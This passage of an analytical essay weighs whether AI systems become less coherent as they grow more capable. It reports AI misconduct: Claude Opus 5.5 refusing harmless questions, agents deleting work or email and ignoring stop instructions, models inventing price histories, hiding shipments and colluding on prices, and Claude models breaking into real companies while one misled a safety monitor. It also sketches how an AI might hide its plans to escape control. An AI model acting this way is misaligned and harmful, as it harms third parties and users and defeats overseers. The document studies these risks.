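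### Evidence from newer models

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) partly supports the hot mess theory, using a related measure. It compares the probabilities that Qwen3 models gave to each possible next word with those of the largest model in the family. The gap between them has a consistent part and a part that varies from word to word. The varying part's share of the gap rose from 31% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters to 49% in the one with 14 billion, but both parts shrank in absolute terms, as they did in the worked example.

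Chakrabarti also found that larger models' long answers deteriorate faster, because one false statement makes the next more likely. On one set of questions, the share of false claims in the smallest Qwen3 model's answers rose from 63% at the start to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The largest model was still more reliable at the end of its answers than the smallest was at the start.

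Difficulty alone doesn't make a model's mistakes random, since errors on other hard tasks are mostly consistent. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested whether models could predict scientific advances and found that every model expected the advances to come later than they did. The typical error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o.

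The broadest test of recent models is in *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026). They gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and each model tried each question six times. The researchers calculated how often a model would get a question right on a single try, and how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each question in a family four times.

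The first two columns of figures below come from the study. The last column is calculated from its results and shows how often a model that failed a question once would also fail it on three more tries.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries | Failures that repeat on three more tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | about 94% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | about 59% |
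| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | about 71% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | about 65% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% | about 58% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | about 52% |

Even a small error rate adds up over many attempts, so all of these models do worse when they have to be right every time. But the more capable models are generally far more reliable, with some exceptions. Google's mid-sized Gemini 4 Neon beat its larger Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Opus 5.5 fell behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, largely because Opus refused to answer some harmless questions.

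The last column bears more directly on the hot mess theory. If models' remaining errors became more random as they improved, a failure would be less likely to repeat. For 17 of the 18 models, the figure lies between about 52% and 71%, with no clear trend. The exception is GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, whose few failures were nearly all consistent. If each of its attempts had an independent 2.2% chance of failure, it would have got all 16 right about 70% of the time, instead of the actual 92.4%.

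More reasoning made Astra more consistent too. It failed 5.1% of attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.2% at its highest. Its chance of failing a question four times in a row was 2.1% at both settings, so the extra reasoning removed almost all of its inconsistent errors and left the consistent ones almost unchanged. The benefit varied widely between models. With more reasoning, the share of families that Claude Sonnet 5.5 got right on all 16 tries rose from about 35% to 68%, while Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed.

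These questions are not representative of everyday work, because the researchers kept only those that some earlier model had got wrong, and most of the mistakes came from misreading pictures. People also get easy questions wrong. Volunteers answered about 91% of a sample of these questions correctly, after the researchers dropped those that too many volunteers failed.

Consistency has improved more slowly in AI agents, which carry out tasks by using software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over 24 months. They measured whether an agent took similar steps and got the same result each time, whether it still performed well after small changes to the task, and whether it could predict when it was likely to fail. Accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only a little.

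Part of that gap may come from how they score consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p*, its consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. As an agent learns a task, its score must therefore fall before it rises. Slow progress isn't a decline, but it still matters to anyone who relies on these agents, and it is a problem for the view that intelligence automatically brings reliability.

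### Whether models have consistent preferences

A model could answer factual questions reliably and still have no stable goals. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of stable goals in models' stated preferences. They made 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a list of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, because a model may favour whichever option comes first.

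They first looked for circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. An agent with such preferences can keep trading one thing for another and end up where it started. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. The share fell sharply as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models.

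They then tested whether a single scale of value could explain each model's choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average value μ<sub>x</sub> and a spread σ<sub>x</sub>, which allows for some inconsistency. The chance that the model prefers *x* to *y* is then:

Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) ÷ √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²))

Here Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given number of SDs. If *x* is worth one unit more than *y* and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. For more capable models, such a scale was better at predicting choices that the researchers had not used to build it.

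Larger models also treated gambles more consistently, valuing a 50% chance of something at close to half its worth. When they could answer freely, the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. The larger a model was, the less it favored outcomes in which its values would later change. These results are the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts, and the last resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom expects of a superintelligence. But Mazeika and colleagues point out that it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

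Some of these preferences may be products of the method. A model with no preference between the options still has to name one, and a trivial association may determine its choice. *Utility Engineering* claimed that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries far above those of people from others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with a neutral option added, and GPT-4o consistently chose it, valuing all the lives equally. A consistent ranking can therefore appear where a model has no real preference.

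Models may also fail to act on the preferences they state. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the method on seven newer models, and the resulting scales correctly predicted 94% of new choices on average. But the outcomes the models said they preferred did not work as incentives when the researchers tried to use them to influence behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites a study by Yamin and colleagues that examined models' actual choices and found only moderate coherence. According to Graham and colleagues, a 2026 study by Ajayi and colleagues found that models that prefer A to B often fail to prefer an improved version of A to B.

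These are good reasons to doubt that today's models have a single, settled set of goals. They are weaker evidence for a threshold, because they don't show that the problem gets worse as models become more intelligent. Ajayi and colleagues found the same fault at every level of capability.

Graham and colleagues tried to avoid the problem of indifference by using 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They put each question to a model 20 times and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Nineteen answers that agreed and one that contradicted them would count as about 1.2 positions. The leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06. The test detects only glaring contradictions, and Graham and colleagues do not claim that these models are coherent in every respect.

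The same test gave very different results for versions of GPT-4.1 that researchers had retrained on a narrow set of bad examples. One version, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked who it was. Another, whose training examples matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, was as likely to answer "Hitler" when users asked about their own identity as when they asked about the model's. Retraining increased the average number of positions by a factor of about 1.1 to 2.3.

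Two of the least coherent versions also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so the retraining had damaged their abilities. All the versions started from the same model and became incoherent without becoming more intelligent. In a few trials with models retrained on politically slanted answers about economics, adding ordinary examples to the training data restored their coherence to its original level.

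## Breakdowns observed in AI agents that work for long periods

Most of those experiments gave a model one question at a time. An agent that runs a business has to build on its own earlier decisions, including the mistaken ones, so it has more chances to go badly wrong. In 2025, several AI systems failed in ways that looked like panic, despair or contemplation, which is roughly what we would expect if the threshold claim were true.

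### The vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day for its location. It emailed wholesalers, ordered stock, set prices and gave instructions to a helper program that filled the machine. No single step was difficult, but a run could take 2,000 messages and cover more than 200 simulated days. Each model had five runs, and one person did the same job for five hours for comparison. The table gives some of the results.

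| Agent | Average final worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned the most on average, but its shortest run lasted only about 18 simulated days. The agent wrongly concluded that an order had arrived, so the helper had nothing to put in the machine. It also misread the rules to mean that the business would fail after ten days without sales. It sent urgent appeals to executives who didn't exist and announced that it was closing the business. It then noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account and tried to report this to the FBI as a cybercrime. When prompted to continue, it replied that the business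 was dead, and later that the laws of physics ruled out the business's existence.

Other models made a similar mistake but reacted differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money, sent demands with shorter and shorter deadlines, and finally gave the supplier one second to pay $30,926.50. o3-mini began writing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and did nothing useful for about 1,300 messages. Gemini 2.0 Flash complained of "existential dread", then started telling a story about itself in which it noticed the date on an email. It realised that its goods had arrived and went back to selling them.

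The breakdowns usually began with a trivial problem that the agent could have solved by waiting. A confirmation email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to restock the machine that morning, although the goods might not arrive until later in the day.

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents broke down because they lost track of a very long text. Each agent could see only its most recent 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), though it could also keep notes. If the growing text had caused the breakdowns, sales should have stopped before it reached that limit. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after reaching the limit, and across the models, the day when the limit was reached was barely correlated (0.17) with the day when sales stopped.

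Another variation removed the daily fee. GPT-4o mini sold no more than it had with the fee, because it got stuck waiting for the next day instead of trying to make sales. This is the study's closest parallel to Cegłowski's idle roommate, but GPT-4o mini was one of the weaker models.

Overall, the results are evidence against a threshold within this range of ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept going far longer than the smaller Haiku. GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini, which doesn't fit the pattern, but five runs per model are too few to conclude much from that.

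### A real shop

Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, then worked with Anthropic on a real-world version. For about a month in 2025, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius ran a shop out of a small refrigerator and some baskets in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for its employee discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

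On 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. When a real employee pointed out that she didn't exist, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning, it promised to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

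Claudius then worked out that the date was April Fools' Day. Its notes recorded a meeting, which never took place, where security staff told it that, as a joke, someone had modified it to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to work.

Anthropic reports one such episode in the month and doesn't know what triggered it or how Claudius recovered. Some of the setup was misleading, since Claudius was told to use email but was communicating through Slack, an office messaging service. A false explanation was apparently enough to end the episode. Its consistency with Claudius's earlier messages may have mattered more than whether it was true.

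Anthropic is more confident about what caused the bad business decisions. It blames many of them on poor tools and suspects that training Claude to be helpful made it too willing to give customers what they asked for.

### Contemplation and self-criticism

The closest match to Cegłowski's contemplative machine comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025), which reports the company's tests of the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended instructions, such as "You have complete freedom." In 90% to 100% of these conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit phrases, emojis or blank messages that stood for silence. Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of about 96 times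 each, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

Anthropic had not intentionally trained the model to do this. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish of Anthropic, the interviewer describes it as some sort of feedback loop. For example, if each reply exaggerated the tone of the last one by 10%, the tone would reach about twice its original intensity after seven turns and about 17 times after 30.

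Anthropic also found that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before the spiritual exchanges began. This would be consistent with a loop of this kind. So the copies may have drifted partly because they had nothing to do and could not leave. The same could be true of the vending agent that appealed to the laws of physics, because the system kept prompting it to continue long after it had given up.

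But the drift also interrupted assigned work. In automated safety tests, where the model had a specific task or role, it reached the same state within 50 turns about 13% of the time. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases. This interruption is the best evidence from real systems for the self-absorption version of the threshold claim, because the model dropped its task and nothing outside the conversation seems to have caused the drift.

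Google's Gemini is the best-known example of apparent despair. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173*, users reported streams of self-criticism between June and early August 2025. In one case, described in Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug*, Gemini wrote that it had made too many mistakes to be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created. In another, it repeatedly failed to fix a bug and wrote that it was about to have a complete mental breakdown. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, its species and all possible and impossible universes, then, as PC Gamer reports, repeated "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

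Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called this an "annoying infinite looping bug" and said the company was working on a fix. A loop would explain the repetition, but not why the model was insulting itself. It may have learned to do this from programmers' complaints about their own mistakes.

### How common the strange cases are

Users chose which Gemini conversations to post, so their screenshots can't show how often the problem occurred. People share such stories because they are strange, and few would notice an agent that restocks a vending machine on time for 200 days.

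Anthropic searched 250,000 conversations between early users and a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4, and its system card reports signs of distress in 0.55% of them and signs of extreme happiness in 0.71%. The most common cause of distress was repeated requests for harmful or graphic material, and another was failure at technical tasks.

Words such as "despair" and "meltdown" may also mislead. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many descriptions of breakdowns and many stories about robots in crisis. A model can therefore produce the language of despair without having anything that works like despair in a person. Depression tends to persist when a person moves to a new task, whereas starting a new conversation usually ends a loop like Gemini's. Anthropic says it is unclear whether Claude's expressions of emotion are connected to any experience. But an agent that deletes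 its work has still failed, whether or not it has anything like emotions.

### Later models

The current version of the vending test, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. Suppliers may try to cheat the agent, deliveries may be late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. As of September 2026, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, finished the year with an average of $15,515.

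In the original test, even the strongest models used their tools much less after about 120 days. In the new version, the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of deteriorating. The two versions aren't strictly comparable, because the new one provides better tools for notes and reminders. But an agent that lost track of its task after a few weeks would do badly in either.

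Newer models have not always earned more. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, less than the $11,182 that the older Claude Opus 5 had made. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times as much as the best model. The best models no longer break down, so most of that gap presumably comes from weaker business decisions.

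The agents' faults have changed as well. Opus 5.5 invented price histories when it negotiated with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 had a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) reports that, in a competition between three other models, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon undercut it. Hiding duplicate shipments requires an agent to keep track of its orders, which the agents of early 2025 often failed to do.

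The spiritual drift also seems to have become less common. *Section 5*, an online summary of Anthropic's welfare tests on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed less spiritual behaviour than the models just before it. Mythos Preview is much more capable than Opus 4, and the summary describes it as probably the "most psychologically settled" model that Anthropic had trained. It still had some problems, including episodes in which apparent distress led it to cheat at its task.

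Claudius also improved in a second phase of Project Vend. But IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the shop got a newer model, new instructions, extra tools and additional roles at the same time, so nobody can tell which of them helped. More generally, improvement in later models doesn't prove that intelligence cures instability, because developers also try to remove the faults they notice. It does show that models can become much more capable without these breakdowns getting worse.

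### What long tasks show

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, uses a broader measure called the time horizon. It gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and measures the length of each task by how long skilled people take to complete it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, when METR calculated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

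Progress then sped up. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, though *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

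Long tasks are a good test of coherence because they give an agent many chances to lose track of what it is doing. Suppose an agent has the same chance of ruining its work during each hour's worth of a task. If its time horizon is one hour, that chance is 50%. If its time horizon is 27 hours, the chance is only about 2.5%, because 0.975<sup>27</sup> is about 0.5. The agent may still make many mistakes, but it has to notice and correct them before they ruin the task. An agent that became less coherent as it became more capable would be unlikely to improve this much.

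But the hours measure how long a task takes a person, and a model may finish much faster. A 27-hour time horizon therefore doesn't show that an agent can run for 27 hours without trouble.

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, so it is reliable only on much shorter tasks. In the same simple model, an agent with a 27-hour time horizon would have an 80% chance of completing a task of just under nine hours, but a 98% chance only if the task took about 47 minutes. Real agents may do worse. In March 2025, METR found that the time horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long as the one for 50%, whereas the simple model implies about a third.

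METR (2026) warns against assuming that people can delegate any task shorter than a model's time horizon, because some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. But METR doesn't report time horizons for 99% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring them would take many more tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

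A time horizon also cannot show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails erratically, a distinction that error-incoherence is meant to capture.

Models have also made less progress on work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results look like poor judgement rather than instability, but poor judgement can do more harm in an agent that works for long periods.

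### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Its fuller assessment in September added a fourth incident. In each test, the model had to find secret information on a target computer. The model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

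Anthropic identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the exercise permitted the attack. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its environment was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. It published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

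At first, Anthropic treated the incidents mainly as operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on the models' explanations. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the history of the run, those copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The researchers also replayed parts of the run with clearer signs of this. Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a later test, its reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors into concluding that nothing real was at stake.

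Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal their actions, and no sign that they had goals beyond the assigned task. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, but it continued in most of the reruns.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while running a vending machine, and Mythos 5, during its intrusion, both stuck to a false account of their situation as evidence against it accumulated. Sonnet was so ineffective that it let its machine run empty and imagined an FBI case. Mythos 5 was capable enough to get around repeated obstacles, so its actions affected other people's computers. Apparent calm isn't much protection either, since Mythos Preview, the "psychologically settled" model, had behaved recklessly in earlier tests, for example by searching a system for users' credentials.

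These faults do not always increase with capability. Biased reasoning has generally become less common in Anthropic's released models, though Mythos 5 is an outlier, and the company thinks changes in training are responsible. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In a separate re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models caused harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time the surroundings were in fact simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

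## Whether an unstable superintelligence would be harmless

Claude Mythos 5 misjudged its surroundings and still broke into other people's computers, so an AI system can be both unreliable and harmful. Defenders of the threshold claim may reply that a much more intelligent system would be much less stable, and so would achieve far less. Even if instability does grow with intelligence, we still need to know whether it grows fast enough to cancel out the extra ability, and what the system does when it misapplies that ability.

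### Capability multiplied by coherence

Sohl-Dickstein, who proposed the hot mess theory, saw this difficulty himself. He suggested that an agent's effective capability, meaning the ability it actually brings to bear on its objective, is roughly:

effective capability = total capability × fraction applied coherently

Suppose a person has a total capability of 1 and applies 60% of it coherently, for a score of 0.6. A machine with a total capability of 10 that applies only 20% of it coherently scores 2. The machine is much less coherent than the person, but more than three times as effective.

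The machine would be no more effective than the person only if it applied 0.06 or less of its capability coherently. Greater intelligence makes a system less effective only if coherence falls faster than capability rises. The table shows the effective capability of three possible kinds of machine, which lose different amounts of coherence with each tenfold increase in capability.

| Total capability | Coherence falls to a third | Coherence falls to a tenth | Coherence falls to a twentieth |
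|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 6.7 | 0.6 | 0.15 |

Only the last column supports the threshold claim. We can't determine from the hot mess survey which column is right, because its raters only ranked entities. Time horizons are better evidence because they measure the tasks that models complete, and their rapid growth suggests that effective capability is still rising.

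The formula is only a rough guide. Capability has no standard unit, so "ten times as capable" has no exact meaning. The formula also counts misapplied ability as zero, although it may do damage. In the example, the person misapplies 0.4 units of capability and the machine misapplies 8, which is 20 times as much.

The danger also depends on how the incoherence is spread over time. A machine that works perfectly one day in five could do something irreversible on that day, whereas one that loses track of its task every few seconds might never finish anything. Some incoherent agents also undo their own work, like a person who keeps making the same commitment and abandoning it. The formula overestimates what these agents can achieve, and what any agent can achieve when every step of a plan has to go right.

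An agent can also use its intelligence to limit the damage from its own incoherence. In the online discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, one commenter argues that a very intelligent agent might leave itself somewhat incoherent because it had better uses for its effort, and still be able to permanently disempower a more coherent but less intelligent rival.

### Inconsistent people

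Humans show that an agent can be inconsistent and still dangerous. People break their resolutions and want incompatible things, yet they decide what happens to nearly every other large animal. The inconsistent goals of the people who clear gorillas' forests don't make gorillas any safer. Sailors wiped out the dodo without planning to, by hunting it and bringing animals to Mauritius that ate its eggs.

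In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for gaps in the argument that AI threatens humanity's survival, and is sympathetic to the idea that AI systems may not pursue goals single-mindedly. But even Grace remarks that humans, though far from perfectly consistent, are consistent enough "to be alarming".

The precedent is limited because people dominate other species collectively, with laws, contracts and written records that make them more reliable than they would be alone. A solitary erratic machine might have nothing similar. Human history also shows only that moderate incoherence is compatible with dominance, so it isn't evidence about a mind far less coherent than any person.

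However, AI systems could have institutions too. Sohl-Dickstein wondered whether internal rules make companies more coherent than the people in them. If so, he suggested, AI developers might do better to help many models work together than to make each one more powerful. A group of erratic models that checked each other's work could then be more stable than any of its members.

### Accidents

Hägele and colleagues expect incoherent AI to cause something like industrial accidents. They point out that inconsistent errors usually build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects them.

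A simple model shows why they still prefer such an AI to one that consistently pursues the wrong goal. Suppose each action pushes a system one unit to the left or right of its course. If the direction is random, most of the pushes cancel out, and after 10,000 actions the system is typically about 100 units off course. If every push is to the left, it is 10,000 units off course. But errors can cancel out only if the system and its surroundings survive each one. If an AI lets a reactor overheat and this damages it, overcooling it an hour later won't undo the damage.

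Small accidents of this kind already happen. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, a forum post about how incompetently people might handle advanced AI, lists several. A programming mistake at OpenAI reversed the reward signal during a training run. Human raters had given sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to make everything as explicit as possible. The staff were asleep until the run finished. At Meta, a director of alignment research connected an AI agent to a real email account. The agent began deleting messages and continued despite instructions to stop, until the director ran to the computer and halted it by hand.

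According to the post, most stories about AI takeover assume that humanity defends itself fairly well, so the AI has to be brilliant. A flawed and only slightly superhuman AI could still do catastrophic harm if people ignored warnings, dropped safety measures to save money or volunteered to help it.

One reader replied that such an AI would be much less likely to kill everyone. AI research depends on chip factories, laboratories and a working internet, and many possible disasters would be large enough to disrupt these but small enough to leave survivors, so erratic AI might halt its own development. This is a good reason to think an erratic AI is less likely to cause extinction than a consistent one with a bad goal, but a disaster that shut down the world's chip factories would still do serious harm.

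A machine that has seized control of its own reward is the least likely to cause accidents, because it no longer has goals outside itself. It would still be dangerous if it defended that reward.

### Danger below the threshold

Even if AIs become unstable above some level of intelligence, less intelligent ones could still be dangerous. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue in *AI Survival Stories* (2026) that humanity could be in danger without any superintelligence. In a scenario they call "supernumerosity", millions of AIs with roughly human abilities control much of the economy and many weapons, and then compete with people for power. Instability that begins well above the human level would not affect these AIs.

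A threshold might even make this situation more likely. If developers found that their models broke down above a certain level of intelligence, they would have little reason to keep building such models. They would probably settle just below that level, where effective capability is greatest, and run as many copies as they could sell.

To protect people, then, the threshold would have to lie above today's best models, which have kept getting more effective, but below the level at which AI becomes dangerous, alone or in large numbers.

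### Selection for stability

Developers can't sell an agent that breaks down in the middle of a job, so they discard unstable models and train the next ones to last longer. Cappelen and colleagues make a similar point about AIs that are indifferent to humanity. If a company built a superintelligence that immediately left Earth without harming anyone, its engineers would go back to work on one that stayed and was useful. They would surely do the same if they built one that only meditated.

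Competition between systems could have the same effect without anyone intending it. If some systems go inert and others don't, the ones still running will eventually be mostly those that don't. They would resemble the evolved minds that Menezes exempts from his prediction.

Even if stable superintelligences are very rare, enough attempts may produce one. Suppose 1,000 teams each build a superintelligence independently, and each system has a 0.5% chance of being stable. The chance that all of them are unstable is 0.995<sup>1000</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one is stable is about 99%.

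The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that each system's stability is independent of the others'. Developers use similar designs, train their models on much the same text and copy each other's methods. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models make more similar errors as they become more capable. If the 1,000 systems were copies of ten basic models, and each copy was exactly as stable as the original, the chance of at least one stable system would be only about 5%.

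The systems might also share a deeper flaw. Suppose there is a 50% chance that no superintelligence can be stable, and that otherwise each system has a 1% chance of being stable. The average chance for each system is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 is stable falls to about 50%, and building more systems can't raise it above that. The number of systems therefore does little to weaken the position of a defender who thinks instability is a law of intelligence rather than a common engineering fault.

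In other ways, the calculation understates the problem. Developers learn from each failure rather than building systems at random. Because their systems are similar, once one team finds a stable design, the others can copy it. But a stable system may have good goals, so 99% is not the probability of a disaster.

One of the researchers behind the hot mess paper argues that commercial pressure doesn't favour coherence in the relevant sense, because developers try to reduce the total number of errors but don't care whether the remaining ones are consistent or random. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks market pressure will produce machines that consistently pursue the wrong goal. But it doesn't support the threshold claim, because a system that makes few errors over a long task is effective whether those errors are consistent or random.

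A system might also try to make itself more coherent, but Grace doubts that this would always work. Her example is an agent that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. It still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences still form a circle. Grace suspects that changes like this are rarer than real improvements. They show that self-correction could be slow, but a superintelligence would probably be able to find a circle among four fruits.

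### What instability makes less likely

Defenders are more convincing when they argue that instability would make some disasters less likely. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a highly coherent AI with a slightly wrong goal might seem cooperative until it turned on people, whereas an incoherent AI would misbehave throughout its development, giving its makers plenty of warning.

This advantage is partly temporary, because developers fix the faults they can see. Early failures would keep people safe for longer if they led governments to ban more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents could lead to such bans, but mainly if an AI clearly caused the accident and small changes to the system would not have prevented it. An agent that deletes someone's email is less likely to lead to a ban, because the failure looks like a bug that developers can fix.

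A long secret plan also requires sustained coherence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI needs several properties at once to escape human control, including some lasting internal state that keeps it pursuing its goals. Without that state, most kinds of loss of control would be much less likely. A system that had to hide its intentions for three years, with a 0.5% chance each day of giving itself away, would have about a 0.4% chance of succeeding. Copies of the same system would also find it hard to conspire if they didn't consistently share the same goals.

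This is probably the best argument that instability would reduce the danger, but it applies much less to harm an AI can do quickly. With the same daily risk of exposure, a plan that takes a week has about a 97% chance of staying secret. A superintelligence might need less time than a person to do most things, so even its short plans could be quite ambitious.

### Weaker kinds of goal

Grace offers a different reason for hope, which doesn't depend on anything breaking down. People who argue that AI will be dangerous usually assume it will be something like a utility maximiser, which always takes the action that scores highest on a single measure of value. But a system can tend to bring about an outcome without taking every opportunity to do so. Grace calls such systems "pseudo-agents", and points out that every real agent is one, because perfect maximisation would take too much computing.

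Pseudo-agents vary widely in how far they go to achieve a goal. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit by switching the heating on and off. A more capable system might also open the windows. Something close to a true maximiser would renovate the house, buy up research and eventually build a mining empire, all to maintain that temperature. Grace imagines a household robot closer to the thermostat, built from a huge number of simple rules about how to move in each situation. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in its design would push it to become more coherent.

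Such systems might sell well. If maximisers tend to produce results their users didn't want, customers have a reason to prefer something more predictable, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace acknowledges that there are also opposing incentives, since a system that works out its own strategy saves its user the trouble. Buyers may also accept side effects that fall on other people.

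*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that developers could choose to build AI that is at most "locally coherent", meaning that it pursues a limited task consistently without having one set of preferences about the whole world. Many tools fit this description. A tool whose goal covers only the next hour has no reason to keep itself running after that.

Grace's argument has one important advantage over the threshold claim, which is that it describes systems developers could make more reliable without making them more dangerous. The tidying robot is harmless because its goals are narrow, and it may be extremely stable. If a system is safe only because it keeps breaking down, each repair makes it less safe. But Grace's argument gives no reason to expect greater intelligence to narrow a system's goals.

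### Instability as a survival story

Cappelen and colleagues ask people who doubt the danger to explain how humanity will survive. They start from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful, and that it will destroy humanity if it does. They then describe four "survival stories" in which one of these steps fails:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
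- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has such a goal.

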